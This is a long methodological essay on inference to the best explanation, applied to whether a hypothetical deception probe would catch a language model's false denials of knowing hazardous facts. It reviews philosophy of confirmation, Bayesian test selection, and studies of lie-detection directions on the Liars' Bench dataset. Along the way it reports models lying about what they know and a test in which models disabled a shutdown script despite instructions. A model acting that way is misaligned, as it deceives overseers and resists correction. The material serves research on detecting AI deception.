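Some philosophers doubt that inference to the best explanation is a distinct kind of reasoning. Fumerton (1980), in *Induction and Reasoning to the Best Explanation*, considers someone who sees footprints on a beach and concludes that a man walked there recently. That would explain the footprints, but so would Jimmy Carter or a cow wearing shoes having walked there. According to Fumerton, we accept the first explanation because of an unstated premise that people made the footprints in the vast majority of known cases. With that premise added, the argument is an ordinary induction from past cases. If we also knew that nobody but Carter could have been on the beach, we could conclude that he made the footprints by combining induction with deduction.

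We might choose between explanations by criteria such as simplicity and the range of facts they cover. Fumerton answers that it would be nice to have a simple theory that explains a great deal, but that these qualities do not make a theory true. If such theories are true more often than others, we must have learned this from experience, which again relies on induction.

If Fumerton is right, the team still needs a track record even if it has an explanation, but a different kind of track record. This one has to show that when people had this sort of evidence that a probe tracked belief, they were usually right.

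A defender of inference to the best explanation can point to causes that nobody has observed. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) gives the example of Francis Bacon, who believed that heat was the motion of particles too small to see. Bacon could not have extended an observed correlation between heat and moving particles, because nobody had observed the particles. Similarly, researchers can only infer a model's representation of untruth from its activations and behaviour. Fumerton might say that science has often succeeded by postulating unseen causes and that this success is the record we rely on. But such a general record would be little evidence about this particular probe. Fumerton's cow example is still a useful warning that belief-tracking does not become probable just because it would explain the 300 successes, since many other things would explain them too.

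Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, goes further and argues that explaining the evidence well does not itself make a theory more likely to be true. He looked in famous scientific cases for a special quality of good explanations that did this, and did not find one. The successful theory usually won because the evidence contradicted its rivals, or because the rivals needed extra assumptions that no evidence supported. Scientists then concluded that the winning theory was true by assuming that nobody had overlooked a better one, which is hard to justify. In his view, each inference is supported by facts about its particular subject rather than by a general rule about explanations.

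Norton also complains that philosophers rely too much on examples about human behaviour. When we see bootprints in fresh snow, the only explanation worth considering is that someone walked there, so the inference looks easier than it usually is in science. The midnight snack in the kitchen is another such example. The probe is more like the scientific cases, because there are serious rival explanations.

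An explanationist can accept much of this. The physics of radioactive decay justified dating very old wood, and Libby needed no rule about good explanations. Likewise, the argument about the probe doesn't need the word "best", as long as the team has evidence of what the network computes when it lies and when it denies knowing something. Norton's criticism is a problem only for someone who accepts the first step because the explanation is satisfying.

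### Whether explaining the evidence counts as further evidence

Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, state a similar doubt more precisely. Let H be a hypothesis, O an observation, and E the claim that H would explain O if both were true. They argue that

P(H | O & E) = P(H | O).

In other words, once we have taken the observation into account, learning that the hypothesis would explain it should not change our confidence.

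*Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* gives one version of Roche and Sober's main example, which is about smoking. A researcher examines a large random sample of people over 50 and finds that 30% had been heavy smokers, but that 70% of those who got lung cancer had been. The researcher then learns that Joe, who was not in the sample, has lung cancer, and becomes more confident that Joe smoked heavily. Finally, the researcher learns that if Joe did smoke heavily, this would explain his cancer. Roche and Sober think it is clear that this last piece of information should not change the researcher's confidence, because the frequencies already determine how confident to be.

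McCain and Poston disagree. Their example in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations* is an urn containing 1,000 imaginary objects called x-spheres. Sally and Tom draw ten, see five blue and five red, and put them back. Both give the next draw a 50% chance of being blue. But Sally also knows that x-spheres explode if stored in unequal numbers of blue and red. If the next ten draws are all blue, Tom should raise his estimate, since 15 of the 20 draws have now been blue. Sally should stay at 50%, because the urn has not exploded. McCain and Poston conclude that having an explanation makes a belief more resilient, meaning less likely to change with new evidence.

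In *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014), Roche and Sober reply that Sally's estimate is more stable because of what she knows about explosions. This knowledge may also explain why half the x-spheres are blue, but that makes no further difference. They say the same about Einstein's theory of gravity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. In their view, the theory gained support from implying the orbit rather than from explaining it.

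Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, disputes the smoking example. He argues that past cancer rates among smokers help us predict whether the next smoker will get cancer only because they are evidence of some causal connection between smoking and cancer, which might be a common cause of both. If we learned that there was no connection, we should conclude that the correlation was a fluke and not expect it to continue. We should then expect the next smoker to be no more likely than anyone else to get cancer.

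Roche and Sober answer that no causal assumption is needed if Joe is, as far as we know, a random member of the population the researcher sampled. We learn the frequency in the population from the sample and apply it to Joe. They also describe a correlation that is reliable without any causal connection. Suppose British bread prices and the sea level in Venice have both risen steadily for 200 years. On days when bread was expensive, the sea was usually high too, and new samples from those 200 years will show the same pattern.

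Their answer works for new cases from the same source, such as another lie about a capital city, but denials come from a different source. When Roche and Sober extend their example beyond the 200 years, they add that there is reason to expect bread prices and sea levels each to keep rising. So they too rely on knowing something about what produces the pattern when they go beyond the period the data cover.

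The team can therefore accept their point and keep the argument. Once the team has accounted for how well each hypothesis predicts the record, it should not raise the probability of belief-tracking just because belief-tracking would explain the record so well. But information about how the network works can still change what the team should expect, as Sally's knowledge of x-spheres did. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, also rejects Roche and Sober's conclusion and argues that explanation affects confirmation through our background opinions.

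### Why good explanations should not get a bonus

An explanationist might want to give good explanations extra probability. Bas van Fraassen argued that this would be irrational because it would expose the person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

Suppose a bettor thinks there is a 50% chance that a probe will pass a certain test, and a 60% chance that it tracks belief if it does. Her rule is to add ten percentage points for a good explanation, so if the probe passes she will actually move to 70%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three bets:

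- Before the test, she sells him a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if the probe tracks belief. They cancel the sale if the probe fails the test.
- They also bet $5 at even odds on the test. She wins if the probe passes.
- If the probe passes, she buys a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if the probe tracks belief.

If the probe passes, the two tickets cancel out and she is down $10 on their prices, but she wins $5 on the test. If the probe fails, she loses $5 on the test. She loses $5 either way, although she considered each bet fair when she made it.

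The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several replies. One is that a rule's other advantages may outweigh this weakness. Igor Douven and others have found that some rules that favour good explanations give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner, on average, than Bayes' theorem does. Douven also argues that whether someone is open to a Dutch book depends on all the rules they follow, including those for accepting bets. He has described a combination of rules that gives explanations a bonus and avoids the guaranteed loss.

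The team does not need to settle this, because the calculation above follows Bayes' theorem and contains no bonus. Explanation affects the calculation through the choice of hypotheses, their starting probabilities and what each predicts. Roche and Sober also object to letting explanation affect starting probabilities. They argue that how much a hypothesis explains depends on what happens, so we cannot give it credit for this before we know what happens. For example, someone's heavy smoking would explain a lot if they got lung cancer and very little if they did not. Huemer proposes only that we should assign probabilities to causes before effects. The objection does not obviously affect this proposal, because it gives no hypothesis extra credit for explaining more.

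In *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, Lange objects from the other side that fitting explanation into the Bayesian framework in this way stops it from counting as a separate reason to believe anything. That may be a loss for the philosophical theory, but it doesn't affect the team, which wants to know how far to trust the probe.

### Predictions that do not explain anything

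A last objection concerns the third step. The claim that the probe will flag the next false denial does not explain why the probe caught the 300 lies, so how can explanation justify believing that claim?

Ryan Byerly raised this problem for Conee and Feldman's view that evidence supports a claim when the claim is part of the best explanation of the evidence. In his example, which Stoutenburg describes in *Best Explanationism and Justification for Beliefs about the Future*, a golfer who has been playing well all day hits a putt that looks as though it will go in. The golfer seems justified in believing that it will, but the ball's going in later cannot explain what the golfer sees now.

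Kevin McCain replied that the golfer's belief that the ball will go in can follow from the best explanation without being part of it. Every ball the golfer has seen rolling like this has gone in, and the best explanation of that includes the generalization that all such balls go in. The best explanation of what the golfer sees now is that this ball is rolling in the same way. Together these imply that it will go in. The conclusion about the probe likewise follows from the explanation and the claim that the mechanism also operates in denials.

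Stoutenburg thinks McCain's reply leaves out an important requirement, that the golfer have some reason to believe such balls go in as a matter of law. If it were a coincidence that every such ball had gone in, the golfer would have no reason to expect the next one to. He also points out that going from observed balls to all balls is ordinary induction, so McCain has not shown that explanation contributes anything of its own.

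Byerly worries that ordinary people rarely have justified beliefs about laws of nature, so Stoutenburg's requirement would leave them with few justified beliefs about the future. This worry matters less for the safety team, which has time to investigate and whose decision could do real harm. The requirement is also sensible for the team. "The probe flags lies" is a generalization from 300 cases, and calling it an explanation would not make it apply to denials. The team needs evidence that the connection between lying and a high score does not depend on something peculiar to lies about the world.

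## Stating why the evaluation works and listing rival explanations

Before the safety team can test whether its explanation of the 300 successes holds for denials, it has to write the explanation in a form that evidence could contradict. "The probe works because it detects lying" is too vague. If the probe misses a lie, the team can say it wasn't really a lie, and if the probe flags an honest answer, the team can say the model must have been hiding something. A more useful explanation lists the steps between the lie and the alarm, so that the team can check each one.

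### The lie probe, link by link

The belief-tracking explanation has four links. Each has a scope condition, meaning a circumstance that must hold for the link to operate.

| Link | Scope condition | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| When the model lies, it represents its own statement as false | The model has the relevant knowledge and uses it while answering | The model says "I don't know" as a stock refusal, without consulting what it knows |
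| This state appears along one direction in the activations | The direction is the same for every kind of lie | The model represents false claims about itself along a different direction |
| The probe measures that direction and not a correlate | The lies and honest answers used to fit the probe differed in nothing else | The lies were also longer or more confident, or followed an instruction to deceive |
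| The score crosses the threshold | New kinds of lie raise the score as much as the checked ones did | The response is weaker, or honest text around the lie dilutes it |

The claim that the model represents its statement as false is the easiest to defend against contrary evidence, because whenever the probe misses a lie, the team can say the model must have believed what it said. To prevent this, the team should decide beforehand how it will establish what the model believes. For the lie about Sydney, it had a good method, which was to ask the model for the capital of Australia when it had no reason to lie.

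The claim about a single direction is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) warns that the hypothesis may not hold on inputs far from those in which researchers found the direction. It cites a feature associated with refusing requests, which researchers had found using chat-formatted text and which failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web pages.

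Direct evidence shows that deception probes can pick up correlates of deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, gave two published probes text that was false but not deceptive, including sarcasm, wrong answers required by a game, and deceptive lines the model was only reciting or translating. The probes often raised false alarms.

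The threshold can cause a miss even if every earlier step works. Say the team averages the token scores and raises an alarm above 1.0. If the five tokens of a false denial each score 3.0 and the next 95 tokens, which give sound advice about laboratory safety, each score 0, the average is 0.15 and the alarm doesn't go off.

All four links have to hold for the probe to catch a false denial in the way the team expects. If the team thinks each has a 90% chance of holding for denials, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that they all hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Multiplying the chances is useful because people can overestimate how likely an event is when they can think of an explanation for it, as they did in experiments mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

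### The same exercise for a behavioural test

A behavioural test needs an explanation too. Suppose evaluators give a model a task, warn it that the computer is about to shut down, and record whether it disables the shutdown script. If they treat sabotage as a sign that the model would resist shutdown elsewhere, they are assuming that:

- the model understood the warning and any instruction to allow the shutdown;
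- it disabled the script in order to keep itself running;
- it would have the same motive in other situations;
- the scoring counts the right actions as sabotage.

Schlatter and colleagues reported sabotage of this kind, even when they had instructed the model to allow the shutdown. According to Gupta and colleagues, a later investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. In that case the second assumption fails, because a model that disables the script to finish its work might not resist being shut down once the work is done.

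The scoring can also go wrong. Gupta and colleagues had language models grade one set of model answers for misalignment, changing only the grading model and whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted as misaligned. The share graded as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### What a good explanation has to do

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for claims about a model's internal workings. A claim should be falsifiable, so that a targeted test could prove it wrong. This excludes many pictures of which words a model attended to, which may help researchers build intuitions but don't imply anything a test could disprove. A claim should be reproducible, meaning that the method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and after small changes to the input. This excludes findings that are really noise. Finally, a claim should be predictive, meaning that it specifies what will happen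 under conditions nobody has tried yet. This excludes explanations that researchers fit to the results afterwards. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. For example, they rate probing as reproducible, but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive.

Their main example shows why reproducibility is not enough. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence does not give the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a gender, and the model used the masculine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor, and that researchers have found a neuron whose activity causes the model to write "el". They could say that the neuron detects doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and is biased, or that it detects men, in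 which case the neuron is no evidence of bias. Both explanations fit every example in the training data, and both are perfectly reproducible. To choose between them, the researchers need sentences about female doctors or about men who are not doctors, such as male nurses.

The team has the same problem, since its 300 checked lies fit two explanations. The probe may track what the model believes, or it may detect conflicts with well-known facts. A case where the model falsely says "I don't know" would distinguish the two, because the model would be lying without contradicting a well-known fact.

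It may seem that an intervention would settle the matter. But if the researchers silenced the neuron and "el" disappeared, they would have confirmed only that the neuron affects the gender of the article, which both readings imply. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, summarise this as "Validation is not identification." A successful experiment supports one causal story over others only if certain assumptions hold, and they want researchers to state those assumptions, as economists customarily do. Their proposal has five parts:

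1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
3. Number the assumptions and give the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change if it were violated, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusions if the core assumptions failed.

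In the invented example, a central assumption is that the lies and honest answers used to fit the probe differed only in whether the model represented its statement as false. Evidence that the lies were also worded more confidently would count against this assumption. If the assumption failed in this way, the team could rely on the probe only for lies with similarly confident wording.

Lin and Liu searched the main text of ten deliberately chosen interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. They also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but this is weak evidence because the people coding those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu acknowledge the worry that authors would include the section as boilerplate, and the team could likewise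 list assumptions without thinking hard about any of them.

### Virtues that help to compare explanations

The standards of Lee and colleagues help to remove bad explanations but may leave several standing. "The probe responds to confident wording" is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, try to say which of the remaining explanations we should prefer. They first require that an explanation:

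- concern the network itself rather than, say, the way software samples words from its output;
- refer to things that really exist inside the network;
- trace a continuous chain of causes;
- make testable predictions.

They then list about a dozen virtues from the philosophy of science. They consider the most important ones for choosing between explanations to be simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

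An explanation is hard to vary if we cannot easily patch it when it fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this, for an explanation E, with the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) is a measure of how complicated E is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

For example, suppose that according to the team's explanation, every lie has a 99% chance of setting off an alarm, and in a new batch the probe misses one lie, a false claim about a river's length. Someone proposes the patch "except for lies about rivers". In bits (base-2 logarithms), the patch raises log Acc by about 6.6, which is log₂(0.99/0.01). But picking out one topic from a thousand adds log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, to k, so the patch is not worth adding. If the probe had missed ten lies about rivers and caught none, the patch would raise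 log Acc by about 66 bits and still add only about 10 to k, and the team should take it seriously.

An explanation's fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data nobody had when it was proposed. The team cares about this most, since the denials are such data, but can measure it only once the data are in. The team can judge simplicity now, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to measure it in interpretability is an open question. They also hold that explanations with these virtues are more likely to be true, which Fumerton and Norton doubt. People may also give simplicity too much weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people greatly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. The team could reasonably use simplicity to reject patches like the one about rivers, but preferring belief-tracking to a rival merely because it is simpler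 would be risky.

### The best of a bad lot

All these comparisons cover only explanations that somebody has thought of. Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation therefore picks the best available hypothesis, which may be "the best of a bad lot". To think that this hypothesis is probably true, we must already think that the true one is probably among those we considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as assuming a kind of privilege, a natural tendency to think of the right explanation when we consider the possibilities, and finds no reason to think we have it.

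Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, gave the objection historical support. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence and were later accepted. We should therefore expect our best theories to have serious rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

In a reply to Stanford, Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the danger varies from theory to theory. It depends on such things as how the scientific community is organised and how long the theory has been around. Failing to find a rival is evidence that none exists only to the extent that we would have found one. Suppose we begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that a serious unknown rival exists. If a large field has looked for decades and would have found it with 95% probability, its failure lowers the chance to

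(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 4.8%.

If three engineers have looked for a week and would have had a 30% chance of finding it, the probability only falls to about 41%. The explanation of a newly fitted probe is usually closer to this second case, so this reply offers the team little reassurance.

Another reply changes the rule of inference. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, argues that we may infer the best explanation only once we have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. On this view, inference to the best explanation comes fairly late in an investigation. Alan Musgrave and Lipton suggested instead that the best explanation must also be good enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, nobody has yet supplied a criterion for "good enough". Davey's condition is more useful to the team because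 it implies that they should look for the obvious rivals before drawing any conclusion.

### Leaving room for "something else"

We can make any list of hypotheses complete by adding a catch-all "something else", which is true if all the others are false. The statistician Leonard Savage recommended this in a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2014). He was answering George Barnard's objection that probabilities must add up to one, which requires a complete list of hypotheses, and that we may not have thought of them all.

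The catch-all, "none of the above", doesn't explain anything. In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén uses the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Someone broke in" explains all of this, while "nobody broke in" explains none of it. If we inferred whichever of the two was the better explanation, we would automatically infer the break-in, and we would do the same with almost any other explanation compared with its own denial. We therefore can't show that the list of explanations is good by comparing its best member with the catch-all.

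The catch-all is still useful as a reserved share of probability. In the earlier calculation, the team gave belief-tracking a probability of 0.5, wording 0.3 and "something else" 0.2, and found a chance of about 60% that the probe would flag a false denial. To get that figure, the team had to assume, without support, that the probe would flag half of false denials if "something else" was true. It would be more honest to let that number range from 0 to 1, which gives a chance between 50.5% and 70.5%.

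*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* uses a simple probability model to show that ruling out a rival explanation raises the probability of the catch-all as well as that of the favourite. Suppose the team shows that the probe does not respond to wording, using a test whose result was equally likely under the other two hypotheses. The wording hypothesis's 0.3 is then divided between those two in proportion to their existing probabilities. Belief-tracking rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and "something else" rises to about 0.29. The chance of catching a false denial is now between 68% and 96%, so the team cannot be sure that the probe would catch seven in ten, even after eliminating the only specific rival on its list.

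Thinking of a new rival can also change the result without any new data. Suppose someone points out that the probe might detect conflicts with well-known facts, and the team moves 0.12 of the 0.2 from "something else" to this hypothesis. If such a probe would flag 5% of false denials, the estimate becomes

0.475 + 0.030 + 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.50 ≈ 0.55,

down from 0.605. Some philosophers think that ordinary Bayesian reasoning cannot handle new hypotheses because catch-alls are defective. de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that it can, since becoming aware of a hypothesis means being able to make finer distinctions within what we already considered possible. The calculation above follows this pattern. In practice, though, if someone thinks of a good rival within five minutes, the team might also conclude that 0.2 was too little to reserve.

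Barnard preferred to avoid the catch-all and compare only how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Theo Kuipers similarly proposed that inference to the best explanation should conclude only that the best hypothesis is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. Neither proposal requires the truth to be on the list. But the team needs to know how many false denials the probe misses. Learning that belief-tracking is better supported than wording would not show this, just as a good ImageNet ranking did not show how many new images a classifier would get right.

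### When the probe was kept because it passed

One possible explanation of the perfect record is that the team built many probes and discarded those that failed. This explanation does not involve the probe's mechanism. Van Fraassen explained the success of scientific theories similarly, by arguing that scientists drop the theories that make false predictions, so the ones we still have are successful.

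Lipton points out that an explanation by selection need not compete with the others. A theory can be true and also have survived because it passed its tests. In the same way, selection may explain why the team has this probe rather than another, while belief-tracking explains why this probe catches lies. He contrasts this with a computer that does nothing when we press the keys. We might infer that it is broken, but we lose our reason for thinking so if we notice that it is unplugged, because an unplugged computer would do nothing either way. In his view, selection does not undermine the evidence in this way, as long as the evidence still depends on whether the hypothesis is true.

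For the probe, this depends on how the team made the selection. Suppose it tried 40 probes on the 300 lies and kept one that caught them all. If every probe really missed 5% of such lies, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 would get a perfect record is about 1 in 120,000. Selection is therefore a hopeless explanation if the probes were that bad. But if each missed 1%, the chance is

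1 − (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

So the record still shows that the chosen probe is good at catching lies about the world, but it no longer shows that the probe misses fewer than 1% of them. If the team had instead kept adjusting one probe until it caught all 300, this would be much more like the unplugged computer, because the team would have got a perfect record almost regardless of how good the probe was. Testing the final probe on 300 fresh lies would solve this problem.

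Testing the probe on new lies about the world would still not help the team decide whether it tracks beliefs or responds to wording. Lipton likewise considers competing theories a greater threat than selection. Any successful theory has rivals that contradict it but share all its successful predictions. Selection can even make a rival more likely. If 35 of the 40 probes had learned to respond to wording, and doing so was enough to catch all 300 lies, a probe picked from those that passed would probably be one of the 35.

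### How to find the rivals

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers write down two to five plausible rival explanations before they run a study. Their examples are that the model was following instructions, playing a role or confused, that the inputs were unusual for it, or that it had lost some of its abilities. At the end, the researchers should report which explanations they tested and which remain plausible. The checklist makes it harder to present a result as though it had only one possible explanation, although the researchers may still fail to list the true one.

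The team can start with the links of the mechanism, supposing that each one fails and asking what else could have produced the 300 alarms. It should also look for common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground, which might arise because bullying or neglect at home causes both. Likewise, if the prompts gave the model a reason to lie in all 300 cases, that reason may have caused both the lies and the activations that the probe detects.

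Another source of rival explanations is the most similar effect already known. Some researchers have found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. Gupta and colleagues asked whether unusual but harmless training data might have the same effect. They fine-tuned a small open model on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Researchers who find a rate of 6% after training on insecure code therefore have to consider that the code's insecurity may explain little of the misalignment.

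Each rival then needs a prediction for the cases the team cares about. A list for the invented probe might look like this:

| What the probe might respond to | Why it flagged the 300 lies | What it would do on toxin denials |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict with a well-known fact | Every lie contradicted one | Miss the false ones, since they contradict no such fact |
| Confident wording | The lies were all flat assertions | Miss most of them |
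| A reason to lie in the prompt | Every lie followed one | Treat true and false denials alike |
| Playing a character | The model lied as part of a role | Miss denials that the model makes in its ordinary voice |

The team doesn't need to rule out a rival explanation that makes the same prediction as belief-tracking for every denial the team will meet, because the decision would be the same either way. All four rivals in the table would affect the decision, so the team has to find cases where their predictions differ from those of belief-tracking and where the team can establish the truth.

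The results may also show that the list is missing an explanation. A forum comment, *How to specially process the special meta-hypothesis 'all-other-hypotheses'*, suggests checking whether all of one's hypotheses are predicting less well than they should. Suppose the team gets the model to deny knowing 40 harmless facts that it demonstrably knows. The probe should flag about 38 of the denials if it tracks belief and about 4 if it tracks wording. If it flags 20, neither explanation is right as it stands, and the team should look for another before asking which of the two came closer.

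## Testing the explanation against its rivals

To find out whether its lie probe tracks what the model believes, the safety team in the invented example needs a test where this explanation and its rivals predict different results.

### Choosing a test

Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, gives a rule for choosing one. For each available test, researchers write down the result m that each explanation h predicts and weight it by the explanation's current probability p. They then run the test for which the predictions have the largest variance,

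V = Σ pₕ (mₕ − μ)², where μ = Σ pₕ mₕ.

The idea goes back to a criterion that Box and Hill published in 1967.

Suppose the team gets the model to deny knowing 40 harmless facts that it does know, as before, and adds 40 honest denials, worded the same way, about things it does not know. The probe passes if it flags at least 30 of the false denials and at most two of the honest ones. Without the honest denials, a probe that flagged every "I don't know" would pass.

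The team gives the probe a 0.9 chance of passing if it tracks belief, since the team could still be mistaken about what the model knows. The chance is 0.1 if the probe tracks wording and 0.5 if something else explains the record. With the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, μ is 0.58 and

V = 0.5 × 0.32² + 0.3 × 0.48² + 0.2 × 0.08² ≈ 0.122.

An alternative would be to test the probe on confident lies about obscure facts. This might expose a probe that only detects conflicts with well-known facts, but a probe that tracks wording would pass as easily as one that tracks belief. If the chances of passing are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, V is only about 0.026. For more lies of the old kind, it is practically zero. The team should therefore run the test on denials, which would change its probabilities as follows:

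| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks belief | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Tracks wording | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Something else | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Resulting chance of flagging a false denial | 0.605 | | 0.83 | 0.30 |

The last row uses the same weighted average as before. A pass raises the team's estimate from about 60% to 83%, and a failure lowers it to 30%. Weighted by their chances of 58% and 42%, the two new estimates average 60.5%, which is where the team started. The team therefore can't expect the test to increase its trust on average, and a test that could only increase it would be a sign of a mistake in the reasoning.

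Guo also shows that V is a sum over pairs of explanations, where each pair contributes p₁p₂(m₁ − m₂)². In the team's test, the pair of belief-tracking and wording contributes 0.096 of the 0.122, or 79%. The test is good at separating those two but does little to rule out "something else", which still has a probability of 0.17 after a pass. If the probe's success rate under "something else" can be anything from 0 to 1, the 83% can be anything from 74% to 91%.

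Choosing a test that the instrument will probably do well on can be worse than choosing one at random. Guo compared ways of choosing a test in an experiment with classifiers of handwritten digits, some of which relied on planted shortcuts. After a single test, the variance rule identified the right mechanism 89% of the time, compared with 83% for random choice and 62% for choosing the test with the best expected score. The variance rule assumes that all tests are equally noisy, and it cannot identify the true explanation if that explanation is missing from the list.

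### False denials in Liars' Bench

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an investigation very close to the one the invented team needs. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. They define a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

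One of the seven datasets contains models' replies when asked whether they know the answers to hazardous questions. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, it contains 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. In 125 of the lies, the model denies knowing an answer that it has been shown to know, as the invented team fears its own model might do about the toxin.

The benchmark's own probe, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this set, far worse than guessing. It used layer 20 of the model's 80 layers. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way at layer 40, it had an AUROC of 0.936.

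This looks like a success, but nearly all the lies in the set are denials of knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. Someone who simply searched the text for such denials would flag 89.9% of the lies and 6.75% of the honest answers. For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC is half of one plus the difference between these two rates:

½ × (1 + 0.899 − 0.0675) ≈ 0.916.

So a word search that doesn't use the activations does almost as well as the layer-40 probe. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the probe caught none of the 139 lies.

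### A direction that followed the words of a denial

Prasad Mahadik and Adrians Skapars proposed a way to find a deception direction without labelled lies. The model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. When Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt this persona direction for Llama, its AUROC on the false-denial set was 0.148 at layer 20 and 0.593 at layer 40.

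The researchers noticed that all eight deceptive characters lied by controlling what they disclosed, and none by pretending not to know. So they added four characters who know the answer but deny knowing it, three who honestly do not know, and three who know and say so. Each character answered the same 30 questions under five versions of its instructions. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers kept only those that were fully in character. The widened direction reached 0.912 at layer 40.

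Their explanation of the failure had apparently led to a successful repair, but the new characters also said "I don't know" a lot, so the direction might only have picked up those words. To check, they built a direction from the ten new characters alone. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials, whether or not they were true.

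The researchers then kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials, on which a word search can do no better than guess. The widened direction scored 0.721, but a random direction could also score that high. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions on the same answers, the top 2.5% scored above 0.733. The lies and honest denials answered different questions, so their activations differed in many ways, and a random direction could pick up some of these differences by accident.

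How well random directions score depends on the cases. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), they scored near 0.5 at telling MASK prompts from ordinary conversations, at every layer of six models. On the full false-denial set, the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926. A probe therefore has to be compared with random directions on the same cases.

Wording explains much of what the persona directions detect, but perhaps not all of it on every model. With the wording fixed, the main persona directions did no better than random ones on Qwen. On Gemma, one was borderline, and on Mistral, the original persona direction scored 0.784, above the limit of 0.755 for random directions.

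### A direction built from the definition of a lie

A model that says it does not know something is lying if it does know it. Al Zami and colleagues used this definition to build a second kind of detector, which they call a knowledge direction. They had an AI assistant write 60 questions whose answers a large model certainly knows and 60 about unrecorded private details of real places, whose answers nobody can know. After every question, they inserted the same denial into the model's reply. They then subtracted the average activations for the unknowable questions from those for the known ones. Because the reply was the same for both sets, its wording could not create the difference.

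This approach suits the invented team's problem because, when the model has already said "I don't know", the team only needs to find out whether it does know.

The results on answers with matched wording were:

| Model | Lies / honest denials | AUROC of knowledge direction | Level exceeded by 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
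| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction separated lies from honest denials on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma. Gemma's set matched only the opening sentence and had too few lies for a conclusive result.

Even on Llama and Mistral, the test does not rule out a rival explanation. The model lied about some questions and honestly denied knowing the answers to others, so the direction might respond to a difference between the questions. A text classifier could tell the known questions from the unknowable ones 95% of the time. The researchers repeated the test with better-matched questions, which the classifier could still tell apart 86% of the time, and got almost the same direction and result. They conclude that the evidence is consistent with the direction measuring what the model knows, but does not establish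 that it does. An ordinary trained probe at the same layer scored 0.779 on Llama's identical replies, which is not statistically distinguishable from the knowledge direction's score.

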